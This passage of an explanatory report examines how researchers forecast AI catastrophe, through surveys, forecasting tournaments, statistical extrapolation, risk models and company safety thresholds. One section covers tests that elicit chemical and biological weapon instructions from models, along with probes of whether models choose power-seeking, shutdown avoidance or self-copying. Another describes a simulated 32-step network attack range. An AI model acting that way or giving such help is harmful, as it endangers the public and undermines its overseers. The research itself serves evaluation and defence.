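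Both market failures were over within an hour. Some philosophers think the worst harm from AI could instead build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, which the usual account attributes to a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms that people usually regard as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

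Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks a related idea into three claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact and together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

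Suppose an outbreak begins in a region where disinformation has taught many people to ignore health officials and a cyberattack has closed hospitals. Fewer people isolate themselves, so more become ill, and fewer of them get treatment. If each problem alone would triple the number of deaths, the two together could multiply it by nine.

Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it is likely. He leaves out the ways AI could make things better, such as by strengthening cyber defences. He and Kasirzadeh are writing about existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if it killed relatively few people.

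If a catastrophe is sudden, nearly all the warning has to come beforehand, because once it starts, people can use only the plans, equipment and automatic controls they already have. If harms accumulate gradually, governments might have years to respond. But each harm may look tolerable or have other possible causes, and nobody knows at what point they would become catastrophic, so action may never seem urgent.

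Bales also assumes the extra time in his model. He stipulates that change will be slow enough for people to engage with, rather than radical and completed over weeks, days or hours. His paper therefore isn't evidence that AI will develop at a manageable pace.

The risk could also build up for years before a sudden catastrophe. If 5% of a country's hospitals gave up their paper records each year, patients would notice nothing for a decade as long as the computers worked. But a software fault in the tenth year would leave half the hospitals without a backup, and people could start dying within hours. Christiano's account of correlated automation failure also describes years of growing dependence followed by a rapid collapse. Measuring that dependence could give a warning even when nobody can predict the fault.

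### How fast AI itself is improving

The pace of AI progress is separate from the speed of a failure. A very capable system could fail slowly, and Knight Capital's fault took seconds to do damage with software that was not intelligent. The pace of progress mainly determines how long people have to prepare. If a dangerous ability is four years away at today's pace, a tenfold acceleration would cut that to about five months, but a hospital would still need just as long to buy and install a generator.

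The usual reason for expecting such an acceleration is that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI. Better systems would amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

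New ideas get harder to find over time, which slows progress. Once AI does all the research, progress will still accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, but it will slow if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

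Those conditions may not be met, because researchers might lack computing power for experiments or data for training, some tasks might be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time taken by each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If each round took three months and doubled the quality of AI, quality would increase 16-fold in a year, which is very fast, but it would still be finite at any given date.

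Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it means that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. In their basic model it happens when

(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of AI ability on new discoveries × effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

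Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. For example, if the first term were 0.4 and the product in brackets were 0.5, the total would be 0.9 and progress would gradually slow. If AI became more useful to researchers, raising the product to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

The economists applied the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They calculated that to meet it, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9%. On this evidence the feedback is not yet strong enough, but they think it has been getting stronger.

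Neither number is precise. The 9% relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached, but they cite this same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The two papers also use "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI ability becomes infinite in a finite time, which is far more extreme than years of progress in a few months. Progress could accelerate enough to disrupt every emergency plan without meeting that definition.

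It might also be hard to tell when a self-sustaining acceleration had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of one. AI could improve quickly just because companies were spending more on chips. In the paper's model, a delay in the feedback also affects how soon a runaway process becomes visible.

Some defences would speed up along with the threats. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could help find and repair software weaknesses about as fast as it helps attackers exploit them. AI might also become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give people more time. Physical defences, such as vaccine factories and backup generators, are the most likely to fall behind, because they take people months or years to build however fast the software improves.

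## What forecasts of AI catastrophe can and cannot show

A government deciding how many generators or vaccine factories to pay for would like to know how likely it is to need them. Forecasters usually estimate the chance of an event by counting how often it has happened, as insurers do with car crashes. No AI failure has killed thousands of people, so forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller accidents, use figures from other kinds of disaster, or ask experts.

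### What a record of zero proves

Suppose an event happens at random, λ times a year on average. The chance of seeing none in n years is

e^(−λn)

The probability of seeing no events in n years falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If nothing has happened in n years, a rate λ above 3/n a year is hard to believe, because it would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

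After three years without an AI catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one catastrophe a year. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

Counting uses instead of years gives many more observations, but it does not lower the limit on catastrophes per year. If a billion people used AI every week for three years without a catastrophe, the limit would be 3 in 156 billion per person-week. The next year would add another 52 billion person-weeks, so the limit for that year would still be one catastrophe.

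The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones and giving them more access. Three safe years of chatbots that could only write text would be weak evidence that agents that can run commands on a company's servers are safe.

Some forecasters combine the record with a prior, a probability they chose before looking at the record. When the record is short, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. After three years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every probability as equally likely, gives a 20% chance of one in the fourth year. Another standard prior gives 12.5%. Someone who started out confident that the yearly chance was about 1 in 10,000 would barely change their estimate.

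### Extrapolating from smaller accidents

Small accidents are more common than large ones, so they might show how likely the large ones are. Seismologists do something like this with earthquakes, using a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

Here X is the death toll of an event, m is the smallest toll included in the data, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, events with ten times the toll are ten times rarer.

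Suppose the data start at 50 deaths, the number in California's SB 53. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many, and the chance that an event with at least 50 deaths reaches a million depends heavily on α.

| α | Chance that an event with at least 50 deaths reaches a million | Average wait for a million deaths, if an event with at least 50 happens every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1,400 years |
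| 1 | 0.005% | 200,000 years |
| 1.5 | 0.00004% | 28 million years |

It would take a lot of accidents to tell these apart, and there is no agreed list of even ten AI accidents that each killed at least 50 people. With ten such accidents and a best estimate of 1 for α, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7, which covers the whole table. With a hundred, it would still run from about 0.8 to 1.2, leaving the chance of a million deaths uncertain by a factor of about 50.

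More data would not solve the problem if large disasters have different causes from small ones. For example, a curve fitted to hospital accidents would not help forecast deaths from an engineered virus, because a faulty dosing program can kill only patients who receive the wrong dose, while a virus can spread to people who have never used a computer.

### Borrowing a rate from other events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes (sets of similar past events) to get a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction within 50 years.

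| Reference class | What he counted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| A new species much more intelligent than the others | Species that died out because of humans or other newcomers | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have seemed capable of ending humanity | 3.9% |
| Products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Critical incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
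| Other alleged threats to humanity | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and others | 0.005% |

The first figure is more than a thousand times the last. Someone who sees AGI as a new species will start out far more worried than someone who sees it as one more threat on a list, even if the two agree on every fact about AI.

The figure for inventions also depends on how they are grouped. No invention has wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff used the prior that gives 12.5% in the three-year example. After n inventions that haven't wiped out humanity, this prior gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of doing so. His estimates range from 0.61% to 6.33%, which implies that he counted about 81 inventions for the lowest estimate and about 7 categories for the highest. Grouping dynamite, TNT and other explosives into one category leaves fewer past cases, which raises the estimated risk from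 AGI.

Freitas-Groff says the figure for existing AI systems rests on a "tenuous and poor fit". He calls the whole exercise rough, and his overall estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Critics of this method say it leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the method is still useful because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to understand disagreements, but the method doesn't give a government a number to plan with, and his extinction estimates leave out any disaster with survivors.

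### What 272 experts thought

The largest recent survey to produce numerical forecasts for the next few years is by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026 and led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

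The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual" and then assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

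Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
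| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigation: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Multi-agent risks, the category closest to coordinated failure, include cascades and conflict or collusion between AI systems. They were not among the five most severe.

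#### Why these are not probabilities of a million deaths

On this scale, a catastrophe can be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as a permanent authoritarian government. This probably explains how inequality and unemployment could have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The experts' written comments suggest that some of them considered financial cost. One wrote that pragmatic measures could not keep deaths from discriminatory AI below 100 over five years, and that keeping the cost below $20 billion a year would be difficult. Five years at that rate comes to $100 billion, which is enough to count as a catastrophe on this scale, although the only death toll in the comment is 100.

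The survey didn't separate deaths from other harm in its 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of a million deaths from that cause would be about 2% if deaths accounted for a tenth of the figure, and close to 20% if they accounted for nearly all of it.

#### The researchers' own caveats

Saeri and colleagues say their numbers summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The panellists were specialists in AI risk, who may not be good forecasters, and some had put themselves forward. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a survey about them.

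The averages also hide disagreement. An average of about 21% could come from a panel in which everyone said 21%, or from one in which four-fifths said 2% and the rest said 98%. The researchers report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. The intervals in the table measure uncertainty about the panel's average, so they are much narrower than the range of individual opinions and don't measure how wrong the panel might be.

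No one can combine the 24 numbers into a total either, because the risks overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count as a dangerous capability and also under weapons and cyberattacks. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance that at least one happened, but if all eighteen described the same disaster, the chance would be 10%. The researchers expect catastrophes to be correlated, and they did not estimate the chance of at least one.

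The difference between the two scenarios may be more informative than the estimates themselves, because the same people used the same scale for both. Experts thought mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half. However, "pragmatic" mitigation had no detailed definition, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing law. People told to assume sensible precautions are in place will also tend to give a lower number, whether or not they know of a precaution that works.

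### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters in an earlier project gave much lower probabilities. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports forecasts by 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded participants both for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

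Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from such tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21.5% for the top risk in their own survey. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Under a power law with α = 1, an event 800 times as large is 800 times as rare, which would reduce 21.5% to about 0.03%. This calculation is crude, since the 21.5% includes financial losses, but it shows that the two groups could give very different estimates even if they disagreed only about the meaning of "catastrophe".

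Experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions but still gave very different forecasts. By the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki.

Surveys of AI researchers tend to give figures at least as high as those of the tournament's experts, although they define the outcome more broadly. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5% among respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When a different group was asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The narrower wording doubled the median, although the probability should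 have been no higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome.

#### Who has been right so far?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI test scores. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

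AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI, but not a very strong one. A forecaster who correctly gives a 10% chance to each of ten possible advances should expect about one to happen, and would look foolish if we examined only that one. The questions about AI may also not be independent tests. If AI improves faster than expected in general, it will beat expectations on several benchmarks at once, so one mistake can produce several wrong forecasts.

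Underestimating AI's test scores also doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the risk of mass deaths. A person who underestimated how soon AI would solve difficult mathematics problems may also have underestimated how soon it could help design a pathogen. But a low estimate of extinction risk might rest mainly on a belief that people will keep control of capable systems, and the benchmark results don't test that belief.

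Waiting until 2100 will do little to show whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. The experts' forecasts imply a 97% chance that humanity survives until then, and the superforecasters' imply a 99.6% chance, so survival would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' view. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

#### Why neither side persuaded the other

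The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good estimates, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the results. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the participants exchanged millions of words over several months but disagreed about as much at the end as they had at the start.

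Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence, but less so if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result was likely to embarrass them.

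That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks today's AI is fairly safe but superhuman AI will be deadly should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100.

Reasonable people can also keep disagreeing because they started with different estimates. Suppose a new experiment convinces both sides that the odds of extinction are twice what they had thought. The superforecaster's estimate rises from 0.38% to about 0.8%, and the expert's rises from 3% to about 6%. They agree completely about what the experiment means, but the expert's estimate is still nearly eight times as high. If they began with different reference classes, such as asteroids and new species, they might not converge even after months of news about AI.

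The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that tried to find the source of the disagreement. The project recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. Their different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. They disagreed more about the longer run and about basic questions such as how much evidence a prediction of human extinction needs. Better evidence over the next few years is therefore unlikely to produce a consensus.

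### Forecasting what a model will do

Another line of research starts from measurements of AI systems rather than opinions about them. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions. If one query in a million produces a dangerous answer, the test will almost certainly miss a problem that users are almost certain to encounter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate such failures from a small test.

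#### What the researchers sampled

An ordinary test records whether the model gave a dangerous answer to each query. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that it would give one, which is more informative. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in every 1,000 attempts, a test that tries the request once will probably record a refusal, even though the probability of compliance is 0.1%.

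For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries intended to extract instructions. They then calculated how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to respond to each query with a particular harmful sentence. Using only 100 to 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compared the forecast with the actual value.

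#### What they extrapolated

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which leads to

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous query expected among n queries. The constants c and k come from the ten most dangerous queries in the small test.

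Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁶) chance of working, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁴) chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula assumes that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one works | Source |
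|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |

In this hypothetical case, a developer who had seen no query with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working could predict that at least one of the first 100,000 users would have a query that worked about once in 60 attempts.

#### How accurate it was

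When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

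They also ran a smaller but more realistic test. They repeatedly sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword associated with each substance. The average error in this test was only a factor of about 1.5.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as a role as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer that any set of instructions would produce, and were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. But the error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently as an agent with access to real systems than its multiple-choice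 answers suggest.

#### Where the method stops

The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but checking this would be too expensive. Their method also depends heavily on ten queries, which might happen to be unusually mild.

A more serious limitation is that the test queries must resemble those the model will receive after release. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. Agents that communicate can also change one another's inputs. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents read what another agent had discovered, so a sample of agents working alone would have poorly predicted the group's behavior.

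Other researchers are working on related methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI estimates how often a model will misbehave with realistic prompts. These estimates become less precise as the behaviour gets rarer. Extreme-value forecasts are meant for those rare cases, but they rely on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

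None of this research forecasts deaths. The main experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, and a more realistic experiment checked for a keyword, which can appear in an answer that is useless to an attacker. Even correct instructions harm people only if someone obtains the materials, makes the substance and releases it where people are exposed. If a developer correctly predicted ten dangerous answers a year, the forecast would be equally accurate whether all ten went to curious students or one went to a group with a laboratory and a plan for an attack.

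## Risk models and the thresholds built on them

A risk model is meant to connect what an AI can do with the harm that might follow. It splits one route to disaster into steps, estimates each and combines the results. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of this approach was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. The study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump stopping, and used the probabilities of those failures to calculate the probability of the accident.

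### From a scenario to a number

For AI, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Define a scenario, such as a criminal gang locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom.
2. Split it into steps, such as getting into the network, taking over an administrator's account and locking the files.
3. Estimate how often attackers would get through each step without AI, and then with it.
4. Choose a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity such as a test score, that shows how much a particular AI model would help.
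5. Combine the estimates into an expected harm and compare it with a limit.

The formula for the last step is

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. With AI they make 2,000 attempts and 5% succeed, so the expected harm is $1 billion, and AI has added $800 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $200 million, and the higher success rate alone $300 million. The remaining $300 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts too.

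The same formula works with deaths instead of dollars, but it doesn't distinguish many small events from one huge one, so a limit on expected harm doesn't limit the worst case. A hundred attacks that each do $10 million of damage have the same expected harm as a 10% chance of a single $10 billion attack.

If an attack has several steps and all of them must succeed, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Four steps at 50% each give about 6%. If AI makes one of them certain, the total rises to 12.5%, but the total can never exceed the probability of the hardest step. Alternative routes raise the probability of success. An attacker with two independent ways into a network, each with a 10% chance of working, gets in 19% of the time.

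### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) uses this method to look for minimum thresholds that all the leading AI companies could share and outsiders could check. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

The cyber model starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers divided this among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, for which they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, or $100 billion. They then assumed that an AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would lead to another 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed, adding $12 billion of damage.

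Across all ten kinds of attack, the AI adds $67.9 billion a year if the public can use it through the company's servers. The total depends heavily on who has access:

| Who can use the model | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
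| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion a year as a rough limit, a figure taken from the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. To stay below that limit, a company would have to cut the danger from public access by about 98.5%. But the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that any one attack would reach $1 billion.

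The total therefore has little to do with mass deaths. Disruption of critical infrastructure, probably the most lethal of the ten categories, contributes about $7 million, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the total. That figure is low because the researchers assumed that an AI model at this level would give little help with operations that usually take a state's resources. If that assumption is wrong, the risk model will miss the attacks most relevant to mass deaths.

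The researchers chose all the parameters themselves, as they say repeatedly. They set the figures for the ten categories so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for how much vetting customers reduces the danger. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. Their estimate of how often an attack on a large company's network would succeed is 60% based on a test of Mythos Preview, but 8.4% when they multiply estimates for each step. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated harm from the two categories that depend on this rate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

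### The 32-step trigger

Anterola and colleagues based their threshold on a test result, which is easier to check than expected harm. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this simulation, called The Last Ones, as a test range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in which the AI has to steal credentials and reach a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

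No AI model finished the range before 2026. Anterola and colleagues regard the first completion as a real change in what AI can do, and they say the trigger would still be valid even if their dollar figures were wrong. The trigger needs that separate justification because their risk model does not support it. They calculate that an AI that never finished the range would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times their limit.

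Ten runs also give a very imprecise estimate of a success rate. If a model succeeds twice in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. To stop one noisy result from deciding the matter, the researchers propose that the trigger should apply only when the lower end of this interval is above zero. However, with the statistical method they chose, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten, for example, puts the lower end at about 0.3%.

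Missing a capable model is the bigger danger. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs would have about a 60% chance of failing all ten. Testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They would also have to use a fixed computing budget, as the paper proposes, because models do better when they can work longer on the task.

#### Two results for GPT-5.5

Anterola and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two successes in ten, citing the company's own report on the model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI first published the same figure, along with three in ten for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives GPT-5.5 three in ten and Mythos Preview six in ten. AISI says it had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, but does not explain the change in GPT-5.5's score.

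The difference between two and three successes could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 meets the proposed trigger either way. Using three would raise the paper's estimate of the harm GPT-5.5 adds from $55.9 billion to $58.9 billion. The choice matters more for comparing the models, because Anterola and colleagues compare the older result for GPT-5.5 with the newer one for Mythos Preview. AISI's later figures show a smaller gap, with three successes for GPT-5.5 and six for Mythos Preview. Two equally capable models, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

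AISI describes its test networks as small and undefended, and the simulated attacker already has a way in, so neither score is the probability of a successful attack on a real company.

### Why there is no number for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues measured harm in casualties and divided an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. They did not calculate an expected number of casualties, because they judged the evidence too thin.

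Part of the problem is that there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Experts can only judge how an imaginary attacker would do, and nobody can check their answers against events. By contrast, police and companies have records of many cybercrimes, so researchers can correct a bad estimate of how often ransomware works.

The available tests also concentrate on knowledge. On one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but no test in the paper specifically measures whether AI helps with releasing an agent. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 100%, while the chance of completing all the other steps stays at 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of success rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, and better planning cannot raise it further.

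That is reassuring only while the laboratory work remains difficult. Anterola and colleagues point to protein-design tools, robots that run experiments and AI assistants that guide people through them. An attacker may also have several ways to obtain or release an agent, so a model that includes only one will underestimate the danger.

Anthropic has compared people's work on biological protocols with and without its models, which comes closer to measuring the whole chain. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

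The paper suggests a future threshold that would apply when experts' estimates, after allowing for uncertainty, implied that AI could double an attacker's chance of success by helping with the difficult physical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates. The threshold would also be aimed at attacks causing far more deaths than the 50 in SB 53, so an AI that helped someone kill a few hundred people might not reach it.

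### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so the paper proposes a limit based on the pace of progress. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. The paper calculates that Anthropic's models gained about 44 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, compared with a trend of about 16. That is 2.7 times as fast, so Mythos Preview did not cross the limit.

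The factor of five comes from OpenAI's rules, while Anthropic's refer to a doubling of the rate over a year. The researchers treat these as equivalent because both produce an extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress, which is 12 more than usual, and a year at twice the rate produces 24 months, which is also 12 more than usual.

But the proposed limit uses only the factor of five. A company could keep up 2.7 times the normal rate for a whole year without crossing that limit. It would gain about 1.7 extra years of progress, well above what either company's rule implies.

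### How companies state their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the rules of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These are capability thresholds, which set off safeguards when a model becomes able to do something:

| Danger | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
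| Biological weapons | Lower: helps people with basic technical training. Upper: helps expert teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does all the work itself |
| AI research | Doubles the rate of progress | Substantially speeds up progress | Makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

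The entries for OpenAI are shortened, and a model can also meet its High and Critical levels in other ways. Google's cyber threshold depends on the harm that would result and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and restricted access to some of its abilities. Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step range, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The company could still choose to apply safeguards, but its policy did not require them.

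Even a written threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has said that, on a literal reading of its upper biological threshold, "many models already" give significant help. It thinks that reading misses the intended risk and expects to revise the wording.

#### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

A risk threshold states a probability as well as a harm, for example no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing a thousand people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks had one in December 2025. OpenAI defined severe harm but did not say what probability of it was acceptable. For misuse, xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability.

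The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get around them.

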